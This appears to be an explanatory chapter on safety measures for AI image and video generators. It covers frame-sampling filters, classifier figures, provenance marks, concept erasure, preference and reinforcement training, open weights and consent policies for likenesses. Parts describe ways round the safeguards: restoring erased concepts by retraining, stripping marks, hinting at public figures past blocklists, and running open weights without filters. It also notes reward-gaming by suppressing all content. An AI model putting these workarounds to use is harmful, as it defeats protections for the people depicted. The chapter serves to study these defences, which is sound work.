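A video filter could check every frame as a separate picture, but this is expensive, so developers often check a sample. The first Sora's output classifiers for child safety scanned two frames a second, and its check for deceptive election content scanned one, according to OpenAI. If a filter checks k of a clip's N frames and the harmful part lasts d frames, the chance of checking at least one harmful frame is at most:

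k × d / N

A filter that checks two frames a second checks 20 of the 300 frames in a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second. If something forbidden appears for a fifth of a second, or 6 frames, the chance that the filter checks at least one of those frames is at most 20 × 6 / 300, or 40%.

A filter that checks every frame can still miss harm that depends on the order of events. A still of a hand near a hot stove is unremarkable, but the clip may show someone forcing a child's hand towards it. If a filter scores frames separately and ignores their order when combining the scores, shuffling the frames doesn't change the result.

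Cao and colleagues compared an image filter with a video filter on a generator that streams video as it produces it. With no filter, viewers saw an average of 46.3 harmful frames out of 81. The image filter reduced this to 14.2 when it checked one frame a second, 12.1 when it checked two, and 9.4 when it checked all sixteen. The video filter, which examined each short section as a moving clip, reduced it to 0.9. This comparison somewhat favours the video filter, because the researchers also used its model, along with other classifiers, to decide which sections were harmful. However, 50 people mostly agreed with those decisions in a blinded check.

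The video model was too slow to run on everything, so the researchers added a small model that checks the generator's internal state before the frames exist and calls the video model only when something looks suspicious. This left 2.4 harmful frames while checking about a fifteenth as many frames of harmless video. *SafeLens* (2026) similarly proposes "fast-and-slow screening" to make video filtering more efficient. Where the user has to wait for the whole clip anyway, a developer can run slower, more precise checks while the video is being generated, as OpenAI did with the first Sora.

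Sound needs its own check, since a harmless-looking clip can contain threatening speech. Checking a transcript, as OpenAI did for Sora 2, lets a developer reuse filters built for chatbots, but a transcript loses tone of voice and may leave out screams or gunshots. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents an open filter that takes audio directly, along with text, images and video.

To test Sora 2's filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people trying to break its rules and ran them through a version of the generator trained to comply with everything. It then measured how much unsafe video the filters blocked and how much harmless video they let through.

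| Category | Unsafe video blocked | Harmless video let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content showing a real person | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Other sexual content | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

Self-harm had both the highest share of unsafe video blocked and the lowest share of harmless video let through, which suggests the threshold was deliberately strict. A film-maker making a drama about depression would have harmless video blocked more often than most users.

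### Sora's age classifier

The first Sora rejected requests to animate photographs of real children but allowed drawings of children, as long as they weren't sexual. OpenAI therefore needed a classifier that could tell a child from an adult and a photograph from a drawing, and it tested one on almost 5,000 images.

| Image | Number tested | Flagged as a real child |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 |
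| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 |
| Drawn or otherwise fictitious adult | 965 | 7 |
| Drawn or otherwise fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 |

Recall was 97.86% (1,555 of 1,589) and precision was 80.95% (1,555 of the 1,921 images flagged). Of the 366 false alarms, 323 were drawings of children, so the classifier was good at judging age but much worse at judging whether the child was real. It would have wrongly flagged nearly one in three uploads from an illustrator of children's books.

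The precision figure depends on the makeup of the test set, in which about a third of the images showed real children. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 uploads showed a real child and the rest showed real adults. At the same error rates, the classifier would flag 98 of the children and about 260 of the adults, so precision would be only 27%. OpenAI acknowledged that age classifiers can systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups, which would concentrate the false alarms on them. The strict threshold is still defensible, since OpenAI was weighing a rejected holiday video against sexual or violent footage of a child.

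### Why image products acquired biological-risk rules

In 2023, testers asked DALL·E 3 for diagrams related to chemical weapons, including a nerve-agent molecule, and got pictures that were scientifically wrong. OpenAI concluded that the risk was minimal, partly because of such errors, but a generator that drew accurate diagrams would not offer that protection.

By April 2026, Images 2.0 could produce detailed infographics with dense, legible text. OpenAI prompted it for images that might help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins, and a bioweapons expert examined the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged them accurate enough to be potentially helpful. Images could now reveal information that OpenAI trains its chat models to withhold, and a filter that checks only the conversation would miss it.

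OpenAI responded by adapting its written biological-risk policy to images and having its safety model apply the policy to everything that enters or leaves the generator. It tested the filter on 772 biological-risk images and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text filters, but gave no figures. As it does for text, it also reviews conversations afterwards for patterns of misuse and can suspend accounts. A filter for this kind of risk has to interpret words and drawings together, which not all image filters can do. *ShieldGemma 2*, for example, states that its model does not cover harm arising from the combination of a picture and the text inside it.

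OpenAI tested Images 2.5 by having it answer biology and hacking questions inside pictures. It adapted the tests from those it uses for language models and marked only the final answers. The model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both subjects, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. The tests measure the generator's own knowledge, but a person could also get the knowledge from a language model and ask the generator only to draw it.

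### Missing context and marks of origin

Filters cannot check captions that people add later, so OpenAI relies partly on marks of origin to deal with deception that its classifiers miss. These marks are meant to indicate only whether a particular company's tools handled the file.

OpenAI marks images in two ways because each fails in different circumstances. C2PA metadata is a signed record attached to the file that can state which tool made or edited it and when. Other software can use the signature to confirm who issued the record. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), a screenshot or a change of file format can remove the record. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is an invisible pattern in the picture itself. It carries much less information but can survive a screenshot or light cropping, though heavy cropping or compression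 can destroy it.

Since May 2026, anyone has been able to upload a picture to an OpenAI website that checks for both marks. If the site finds either one, an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture. According to OpenAI, a mark doesn't show how much the tool changed, who used it or whether the caption is true. A real news photograph that somebody colour-corrected in ChatGPT could therefore carry the same kind of mark as an invented scene, and someone who wanted to discredit the photograph could add a mark by running it through the editor.

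Finding no mark proves even less, because the picture may be real, may come from another company's generator or an older OpenAI model, or may have lost its marks, which OpenAI warns developers can happen. The marks are invisible, so somebody scrolling past the picture won't know about them unless the platform checks for them and displays a label.

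## Training the generator itself

Filters work only while someone runs them, and developers would depend on them less if the generator itself did not produce forbidden pictures. Developers can choose its training data, steer it while it generates a picture, remove a concept after training, or train it on judgements about which pictures are better. These techniques have cut unsafe results by between a quarter and 98%, depending on the method, its settings and the test, but they have usually made harmless pictures somewhat worse. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 showed that commercial systems still need filters.

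### Filtering the training data

A generator trained on few explicit pictures should be worse at making them. OpenAI therefore tried to remove the most explicit material from DALL·E 3's training data, including graphic sex and violence, and some hate symbols.

OpenAI's strict sexual-content filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so the generator had fewer to learn from and was less likely to draw women. OpenAI suggests this imbalance arose because public collections contain more sexualised pictures of women, and because the filters may have learned a bias. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for subcategories such as graphic sexualisation, which also left it with more training data. The looser filters presumably let more suggestive pictures through, which would have made the checks after generation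 more important.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 took a stricter approach and retrained the model on data filtered to remove explicit images, using 150,000 hours of computation on graphics processors. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with version 1.4 on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users. Schramowski and colleagues had collected the prompts because they were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the older model and 417 from the filtered one.

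Filtering therefore removed only about half of the problem, possibly because the developers filtered the data for the generator but not for the text encoder, which had already learned from unfiltered material. Some users also thought the new model's pictures were worse in general, but because training runs are so expensive, it is hard to establish whether the filtering was responsible.

The training data also affects who appears undressed. Schramowski and colleagues found that 90% of the 100 pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data closest to the phrase "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. When they used the phrase as a prompt, more than 75% of the generated pictures contained nudity, compared with an average of 35%. They still advise against removing all such material from the training data, because a generator must learn what a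 concept looks like before a developer can steer it away from that concept.

### Steering away from a concept during generation

Their own method, Safe Latent Diffusion, relies on that knowledge. It adds a term to the guidance formula, in which the program strengthens whatever the prompt contributes to the noise estimate:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

Here u is a written list of unwanted concepts, such as violence, nudity and drug use. The network now estimates the noise three times at each step, once without a prompt, once with the user's prompt and once with the list. The formula subtracts γ, the direction in which the list would move the picture. The factor μ limits this correction to the parts of the picture that the user's prompt is moving towards the unwanted concepts. It is 0 elsewhere and never more than 1.

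Suppose the estimate at one point is 0.20 without a prompt, 0.25 with the prompt and 0.26 with the list. The prompt and the list raise the estimate by almost the same amount, so μ is 1 and γ is 0.06. With a guidance weight of 8, the result is 0.20 + 8 × (0.05 − 0.06) = 0.12, compared with 0.60 under ordinary guidance. If the estimate with the list were 0.15 instead, μ would be 0 and the result would stay at 0.60.

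The program can also wait a few steps before it begins to steer, so that the overall composition has time to form and only the details change. Schramowski and colleagues tested four strengths on the I2P prompts:

| Strength of steering | Pictures classed as inappropriate |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Weak | 29% |
| Medium | 19% |
| Strong | 13% |
| Maximum | 9% |

Two classifiers labelled the pictures with a false-alarm rate of roughly 9%, so many of those still labelled inappropriate at maximum steering strength may have been harmless. When a prompt led to nudity, medium steering tended to add a bikini and strong steering something more like a dress. In a user study, participants rated the steered picture as good as or better than the original in about 63% of judgements.

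DALL·E 3's steering used a trained classifier instead of a written list, and ran only after the output filter had flagged a first attempt, so most requests took no extra time. OpenAI reported that, on a set of prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive pictures, the launch version produced them 0.7% of the time. That figure covers the whole launch version, so it doesn't isolate the effect of steering.

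A fixed strength is too much for some prompts and too little for others. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a small network to choose the strength during generation. The generator itself stays unchanged. At regular intervals, the system does the following:

1. It estimates the finished picture from the half-denoised one, by subtracting all the noise that the generator currently predicts.
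2. A small model scores how unsafe that picture is likely to be.
3. The new network picks a strength between 0 and 1.
4. The system suppresses only the parts of the noise estimate where the prompt and an unsafe concept pull in the same direction, and by no more than the prompt itself contributes there.

The network earns a reward when the unsafe score falls. It loses reward for strong interventions and for moving the picture far from its original course. Without those penalties, it could score well by steering as hard as possible on every prompt. It gets a further reward at the end if the picture is attractive, safe and true to the prompt. Han and Lee report better results than earlier methods on both ordinary and adversarial prompts. However, the unsafe scores come from a nudity detector and OpenAI's moderation service, so the network cannot learn a better definition of "unsafe" than theirs.

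### Removing a concept from the weights

Steering is an extra step that anyone running the model can skip. Concept erasure instead changes the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so there is no separate step to skip.

The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* starts with two copies of the generator and trains only one. The frozen copy estimates the noise in a partly denoised picture twice, once with the unwanted concept as the prompt and once with no prompt. When the other copy receives the concept as its prompt, it learns to produce this estimate:

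target = ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The training target is the guidance formula with the prompt's contribution reversed. If the estimates are 0.20 without the prompt "nudity" and 0.25 with it, a strength η of 1 gives a target of 0.15. After training, a prompt for the concept moves the picture away from it. The developer needs only the concept's name, because the generator itself produces the training pictures.

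Gandikota and colleagues could retrain either of two groups of weights. Retraining the layers that connect the prompt to the picture mostly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits concepts such as a named style. Retraining the other layers affects the concept whatever the prompt says. They did this for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it. On the I2P prompts, the number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the model trained on filtered data, and the retraining took a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train that model.

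Stronger erasure did more damage to everything else. The researchers measured this by having the generator draw ten kinds of everyday object and checking whether a classifier still recognised them:

| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Fall in recognition of unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removed another 9 percentage points of nudity and multiplied the damage by almost five.

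Erasing objects gave uneven results. Erasing "French horn" reduced the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised one from 99.6% to 0.4%, but the classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" removed crosses but not the buildings, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures.

The damage tends to be worst for related concepts. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) notes that erasing "nudity" makes pictures of "woman" and "person" worse, which resembles the side effect of strict data filtering. *SPEED* (2025) shows that small errors in preserving other concepts also add up as a developer erases more concepts. In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to remove 723 harmful concepts with earlier methods, and every method collapsed. This is a serious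 obstacle because a real content policy covers far more than one concept.

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the evidence that newer methods had solved the problem of side effects. Researchers had usually measured side effects with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt overall. Neither reliably detects errors such as a vase of the wrong colour or a missing dog, so Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues used TIFA, a test made up of specific questions about each picture.

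They looked mainly at methods that retrain the text encoder. One, DES, had a slightly better FID than the original model and nearly the same CLIPScore, but its TIFA score was 71.6, compared with 76.3 for the original. The score fell most on prompts about food, by 13.0%, although the training was meant to remove unsafe content. Another method, AdvUnlearn, had a TIFA score of only 63.1. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) separately compared methods on the I2P prompts and found AdvUnlearn among the best at removing nudity, with 23 detections of exposed body parts against 646 for the original model. That comparison did not show how the method affected ordinary prompts.

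Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the numbers that represent prompts. They measured how widely these are spread:

S = average of ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Here zᵢ represents one prompt and z̄ is the average over all prompts. Safety training with DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to 72%. When prompts are closer together, the generator has less information to tell "three golden retrievers" from "two golden retrievers". Adding penalties for shrinking the spread and for changing which prompts are most alike raised the TIFA score to 75.4, close to the original. Attempts to get unsafe pictures then succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the unprotected model. Because the repair worked, the shrinking is probably a cause of the damage and not just a symptom.

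Erasure can also be incomplete. A generator may stop drawing a concept in response to ordinary prompts but still be able to draw it, and researchers have repeatedly found that erased concepts can return. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish making a concept less likely to appear from merely interfering with how a prompt guides the model towards it. They found a trade-off between limiting side effects and resisting deliberate attempts to recover the concept, so a developer can't safely assume that a method with few side effects has removed the concept for good.

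### Learning from preferred and rejected pictures

Chatbot developers train a model on judgements about which answers are better, and rarely try to delete a topic from it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

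Generators are harder to train this way. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, cites the cost of having people compare pictures and the many denoising steps needed to make each one. DPO also requires the probability that the model assigns to each answer. A language model gives this word by word, but there is no practical way to calculate it for a diffusion model's finished picture.

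Diffusion-DPO gets round this by using the model's denoising error as a stand-in. If a model is good at removing noise from a particular picture, that picture is close to what it would produce. As Liu, Chen and colleagues set it out, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(−β · {[E(x⁺) − E_ref(x⁺)] − [E(x⁻) − E_ref(x⁻)]})

- x⁺ is the preferred picture and x⁻ the rejected one, both for the same prompt.
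- E is the error of the model in training when it estimates the noise added to a picture, and E_ref is the error of a frozen copy of the original model.
- The first square bracket is negative if training has made the model better at the preferred picture. The second is positive if training has made it worse at the rejected one.
- β sets how strongly these differences count.
- σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and −log makes the loss large when that number is close to 0.

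Suppose the original model has an error of 0.10 on both pictures and β is 100. Before training, both brackets are 0, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the error on the preferred picture to 0.08 and raises the error on the other to 0.11, the difference between the brackets is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03. Multiplying by −100 gives 3, σ(3) is 0.95, and the loss falls to 0.05. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a fuller version of the formula, which also weights each example by how noisy the picture is.

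The loss depends only on the gap between the two brackets, so it can stay the same while the model gets worse at both pictures. If the errors rose to 0.12 on the preferred picture and 0.15 on the rejected one, the gap would still be −0.03 and the loss would still be 0.05. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-SDPO* that this can happen with standard Diffusion-DPO. Their remedy weakens the push away from the rejected picture whenever that push would harm the preferred one.

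To use DPO for safety, Liu, Chen and colleagues needed pairs of images in which the safe one was preferred. They had a language model write prompts containing each of their 723 harmful concepts, then rewrite each prompt to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. The generator produced an image from each version. They then trained it to prefer the safe image even when given the unsafe prompt. They also trained it on each safe image with its own safe prompt, so that it wouldn't learn to ignore prompts in general.

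The researchers trained separate small add-ons for categories such as violence and sexual content, then merged them. This worked better than training one model on everything. They suspect the task is hard because the same object, such as a knife, can be harmless in a kitchen scene but threatening in a scene of harassment. The merged add-on reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's share of inappropriate pictures from 51% to 7% on test prompts like those in training. The share fell from 36% to 11% and from 52% to 16% on two sets of prompts written by people, which are probably a better guide to real use.

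The researchers also tested the closest equivalent of a chatbot's refusal, by training the generator to answer unsafe prompts with a black picture or a warning sign:

| What the generator learned to prefer for an unsafe prompt | Inappropriate pictures |
|---|---|
| A black picture | 21% |
| A warning sign over the unsafe picture | 16% |
| A similar but safe picture | 7% |

A similar safe picture differs from the unsafe one mainly in the harmful element, so comparing the two shows the model what to change. A black picture differs in every respect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harmful element. The generator therefore learned to produce a similar safe picture, the visual counterpart of a safe completion, more easily than it learned to refuse with a black one. The user still isn't told why the picture differs from the request.

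### Reinforcement learning for generators

In online reinforcement learning, the generator makes new pictures throughout training and learns from their scores, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models that many newer image and video generators use. A flow-matching model normally follows a fixed path from static to picture, so it has no random choices to learn from. The researchers added randomness to each step while preserving the overall range of pictures. They also cut the number of steps per picture from 40 to 10 during training, which made training more than four times as fast.

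For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the prompt asks for four giraffes, the reward is 1 minus 0.25 for each giraffe too many or too few. Pictures with four, three, three and two giraffes earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the steps that led to the first picture more likely and those that led to the last one less likely.

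Accuracy on GenEval, a test of counting, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%, and accuracy in drawing written text rose from 59% to 92%. The researchers also penalised the model for drifting too far from the original. Without that penalty, it reached the same GenEval score but picture quality fell sharply. When the reward was a model of human taste, training without the penalty preserved quality, but the model produced almost identical pictures from different starting static. That would be a problem for a developer who also wants varied pictures of doctors.

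### What the rewards measure

Those rewards measured counting, spelling and popularity with human judges, and none concerned rules. Such rewards are typical. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes models of human preference as the main type of reward for image generators, and Kumar and colleagues observe that earlier reinforcement learning for diffusion mostly aimed at beauty and prompt-following. Researchers who considered safety usually just kept unsafe prompts out of training.

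A reward for following the prompt can work against the rules. If the prompt asks for a naked person, the picture that matches it best is the one that a developer may want to prevent. Kumar and colleagues therefore change what counts as a match. Their reward model represents pictures and text as lists of numbers in a shared space, and they calculate a "safe" direction in it:

v = average of safe descriptions − average of unsafe descriptions, scaled to length 1

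If a prompt points away from v, the system adds half of v to it before measuring how well the image matches it. The generator therefore gets the highest reward for an image that is close to the request but shifted towards safety. This training doesn't require a matching safe picture for the generator to copy.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 in two main versions and tested both on the I2P prompts:

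| | Original model | Main version | Version without positive examples of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections of exposed body parts | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Pictures classed as inappropriate, all categories | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |

The paper's abstract reports both 15 detections and 18.07%, but no single version achieved both. The main version is more useful because its training prompts were mostly about nudity, yet the improvement extended to violence and self-harm. Its GenEval score also rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, probably because some training prompts resembled that test. FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28.

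Penalising unsafe output alone is a poor way to teach a generator safety. In another of their experiments, the generator trained only on unsafe prompts and lost reward for matching them. Unsafe content almost disappeared, but FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49, a sign that the pictures had deteriorated badly. *GuardPaint* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reward for changing the unsafe region of a picture. The model could earn a high reward by suppressing everything in that region, much as a chatbot can learn to refuse everything. This left the picture incoherent, so the reward needed a cap.

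Even these safety rewards reduce a policy to a direction or a score. OpenAI's rule on gore has exceptions for history, news and art, and no fixed "safe" direction can represent them. Filters that take a written policy as input are better suited to handling such exceptions, and a developer could in principle use one to supply the reward. The generator would then learn from judgements based on the policy, but also from the filter's mistakes. It could become especially good at producing violations the filter misses, so the developer would need a different filter to check the results.

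### Generators that can answer in words

A model that produces both text and pictures could refuse a request in writing, as a chatbot does. Janus-Pro, an openly released model, handles text and pictures as one sequence, so it can respond with either. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The researchers trained Janus-Pro to draw feet, then trained it to answer requests for such pictures with a sentence saying that it could not generate harmful images.

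The model mostly failed to refuse when a prompt used a rare expression for the same thing. It had evidently linked the refusal to familiar wording rather than to the picture it was about to draw. Chatbots have a similar weakness, but it is a greater problem here because the prompt is text and the forbidden content is an image. The experiment shows that combining language and image generation in one model isn't enough to make what it learns about language apply to its pictures. It tested only one fairly small model and one concept, so it doesn't establish that larger models would fail in the same way.

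A natural next step would be to extend OpenAI's safe-completion training to image generators, so that a model reasons about what the requested image would show before drawing it. Images 2.0's thinking mode does something similar.

### Open weights

When a company publishes a generator's weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the filters, the prompt rewriting, the chat model's refusals and the steering during generation.

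Changes to the weights last longer. Gandikota and colleagues present models with erased concepts as safe to distribute for this reason, and Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend merging their safety add-on into the model before release so that users can't easily detach it. But users can also retrain a model, which takes little computing power or data. Each of the safety add-ons for Stable Diffusion took about two hours to train on a single graphics card, and other researchers have taught generators new subjects from a handful of pictures. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* therefore goes too far in claiming that users can't circumvent erasure even with access to the weights. Erasure prevents people from generating a concept with the model as released, but it gives much less protection against someone determined to restore that concept.

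Filtering the training data leaves the least for such a person to recover, though Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows that it still leaves something. It is therefore the most important safeguard against material with no legitimate use, above all child sexual abuse material. It is less suitable for nudity or violence in general, because it removes them for all users.

Open models also help research. Nearly all the experiments in this section needed one, because researchers can't erase a concept from a generator, read its noise estimates or measure the spread of its prompts if they can only send requests to a company's server. Published weights also remain available for other people to check results, unlike a retired hosted model such as DALL·E 3. But researchers often choose old models. Kumar and colleagues' 2026 study used a version of Stable Diffusion from 2022, so its figures may not apply to current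 generators.

For artists, the main benefit is control. Schramowski and colleagues point out that an adult artist may accept nudity in an oil painting that would be a problem for a child using the model. With an open generator, the artist can choose weak steering and a school can choose the maximum. A horror illustrator can work without a hosted service wrongly refusing requests, and a painter can train a copy on her own pictures without sending them to a company.

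People who want to hurt others have the same freedom, and the developer can't take it back. A company that finds a fault in a hosted generator can add a filter for all its users at once. If the weights are already public, it can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

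## Depicting real people: bans, opt-outs and consent

A likeness is a recognisable depiction of a real person's face, body or voice. Whether a likeness is acceptable often depends on whether the person agreed to it, which a filter can't detect from the picture. Developers therefore need a default for people who have neither agreed nor refused, and OpenAI has tried three.

| | DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | 4o image generation (March 2025) | Sora 2 (September 2025) |
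|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No public figures | Adult public figures allowed | No real people |
| Exception | None | People who opt out | People who opt in |
| Who has to act | OpenAI, by catching every case | The person depicted | Anyone who wants to depict somebody else, by getting permission |
| Who is left unprotected | Public figures whom the safeguards fail to recognise | People who don't know they can opt out | The dead |

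### DALL·E 3's ban on public figures

OpenAI gave misinformation, consent and misrepresentation as its reasons for the ban. In a trial of an early version, more than 100,000 requests produced about 3,500 images containing public figures. Some of the prompts behind these images named nobody, and "a famous pop-star" could be enough to produce a real one. Removing names from prompts therefore wasn't enough, and OpenAI added refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist and an output filter for famous faces.

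It then ran two tests. For the first, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures. A classifier picked out the images with faces, GPT-4 identified the faces, and people reviewed the results. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's. The starting figure is low for prompts that all asked for a public figure, probably because the early version already had some safeguards. The test therefore measures the effect of the additional safeguards, not how often a generator with no safeguards would draw public figures. If the test produced about 500 images, the launch version's true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

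The second test used 500 prompts from the trial that OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures. These were less explicit than GPT-4's prompts and closer to real use:

| Result | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | about 36.5% |
| Picture with a public figure | about 0.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the prompts produced no picture, but about one in fifty of the pictures produced still showed a public figure. The image component stopped almost as many requests as ChatGPT did, so a chat model's judgement of the request was not enough.

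Both tests measured only whether a famous face appeared. Under a total ban every such picture was a violation, so OpenAI had no reason to record how many requests were for satire, news or teaching. One of its own examples suggests what users lost. A prompt for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became "a well-respected elderly black politician". Mandela had died in 2013, so the ban evidently covered historical figures too. A teacher preparing a lesson on the end of apartheid would have got a picture of an anonymous old man, and a cartoonist mocking a president would have got a picture of a stranger or a refusal. When OpenAI lifted the ban in 2025, it listed educational, historical, satirical and political speech among the uses this could allow.

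### The opt-out for 4o image generation

OpenAI let users of 4o image generation depict adult public figures, under the same safeguards it applied to edits of photographs of people. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, along with erotic, hateful and some violent material. Public figures who objected to being depicted could fill in a form to opt out.

Joanne Jang, quoted by BGR, explained that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted often blur. OpenAI wanted a policy that applied equally to everyone "regardless of their 'status'", so anyone the model could depict could join the list. BGR thought OpenAI had made deepfakes far too easy.

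An opt-out protects only people who know about it. Two weeks after the launch, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a large number of pictures of public figures and said Australian politicians had either chosen not to opt out or didn't know they could. Not opting out is poor evidence of consent, because nobody can tell from the outside whether a politician welcomes satire or has never heard of the form.

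Enforcing an opt-out is also harder than it sounds. A developer can block a name easily, but testers of DALL·E 3 got pictures of famous people by hinting at who they were. To catch those cases, an output filter has to compare each generated face with every face on the list. Suppose the list has 10,000 people and the filter wrongly matches a stranger to any one of them once in a million comparisons. The chance that it wrongly matches a stranger to somebody on the list is then:

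1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

People make 4 billion images each week with OpenAI's products. If one in ten showed a single invented face, such a filter would wrongly block about 4 million of them. The company would also have to store facial data on the people who had asked it not to use their faces. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain how the company enforces its list.

Private people face a different risk, because a generator usually can't draw them from a name but can alter a photograph of them. OpenAI's policy for image tools forbade users from editing pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. On paper, this gave private people stronger protection than public figures, who had to object to being depicted, but the system had no way to check whether the user had obtained consent.

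At launch, OpenAI also blocked edits of realistic photographs of children, and this stopped some adults from editing pictures of themselves. OpenAI had deliberately tuned its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, so it could mistake a young-looking woman for a child. In a test, the classifier recognised 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults.

Meta tried a much broader opt-out in July 2026. Its Muse Image model let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta did not notify the people depicted. Opting out took many steps through the account settings, and Meta withdrew the feature after a public uproar, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*. Meta's opt-out required everybody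 with a public account to be as vigilant as politicians, who have staff to follow the news for them.

### Sora 2's cameo feature

OpenAI reversed its opt-out default for Sora 2. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) states the goal of putting people in control of their likeness "end-to-end". OpenAI also said its policies were stricter than those for images because video was more realistic and added motion and sound. The opt-out for images stayed in force, so for a time users could make a picture of a living president in ChatGPT but not a video of one in Sora.

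To opt in, a person recorded a "cameo", a video of themselves from several angles with a sample of their speech. They then chose which other users could put them in videos, and could withdraw that permission at any time. They could see and delete any video they appeared in, including other people's unpublished drafts. They could also set conditions, such as always appearing in a fedora. OpenAI blocked other videos of real people, and at launch it restricted uploads of photographs showing a realistic person.

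This gave living people far more protection than an opt-out form they might never hear of. It also ruled out most satire of powerful people, since a politician could decline to record a cameo, or record one and then delete any sketch they thought went too far.

### Disputes over the dead and over performers

Sora allowed users to depict many dead people, even though the dead can't record a cameo. Fake videos soon spread showing Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. Other users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. King's daughter Bernice agreed and called the use of her father's image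 "demeaning, disjointed", according to Fortune (2025).

On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora would block videos of him. Their joint statement acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but also gave OpenAI's view that the person depicted and their relatives should have the final say over a likeness (Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*). Sora had in effect been running an opt-out for the dead, in which videos continued until a family complained. That works best for people with organised estates, because someone who died without one, or whose relatives don't follow social media, may have nobody to object.

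American rules on likeness vary by state, so the law didn't settle the matter for OpenAI. In California, heirs hold the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. Martin Luther King Jr. was killed in 1968, so under the same rule his heirs would hold the rights until 2038, while anyone could depict Abraham Lincoln.

Sora generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, although he had never opted in. He alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which published a joint statement on 20 October with Cranston, OpenAI and talent agencies. According to the statement, OpenAI had required an opt-in from the start, regretted these "unintentional generations" and had since strengthened its safeguards. In TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, Cranston says he was concerned for all performers whose work and identity people could misuse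 in this way.

OpenAI's rules already prohibited the depictions of Cranston, so the remedy was better filters. In King's case, the company had to change the rule because it had allowed the depictions.

### Attested consent and Sora's closure

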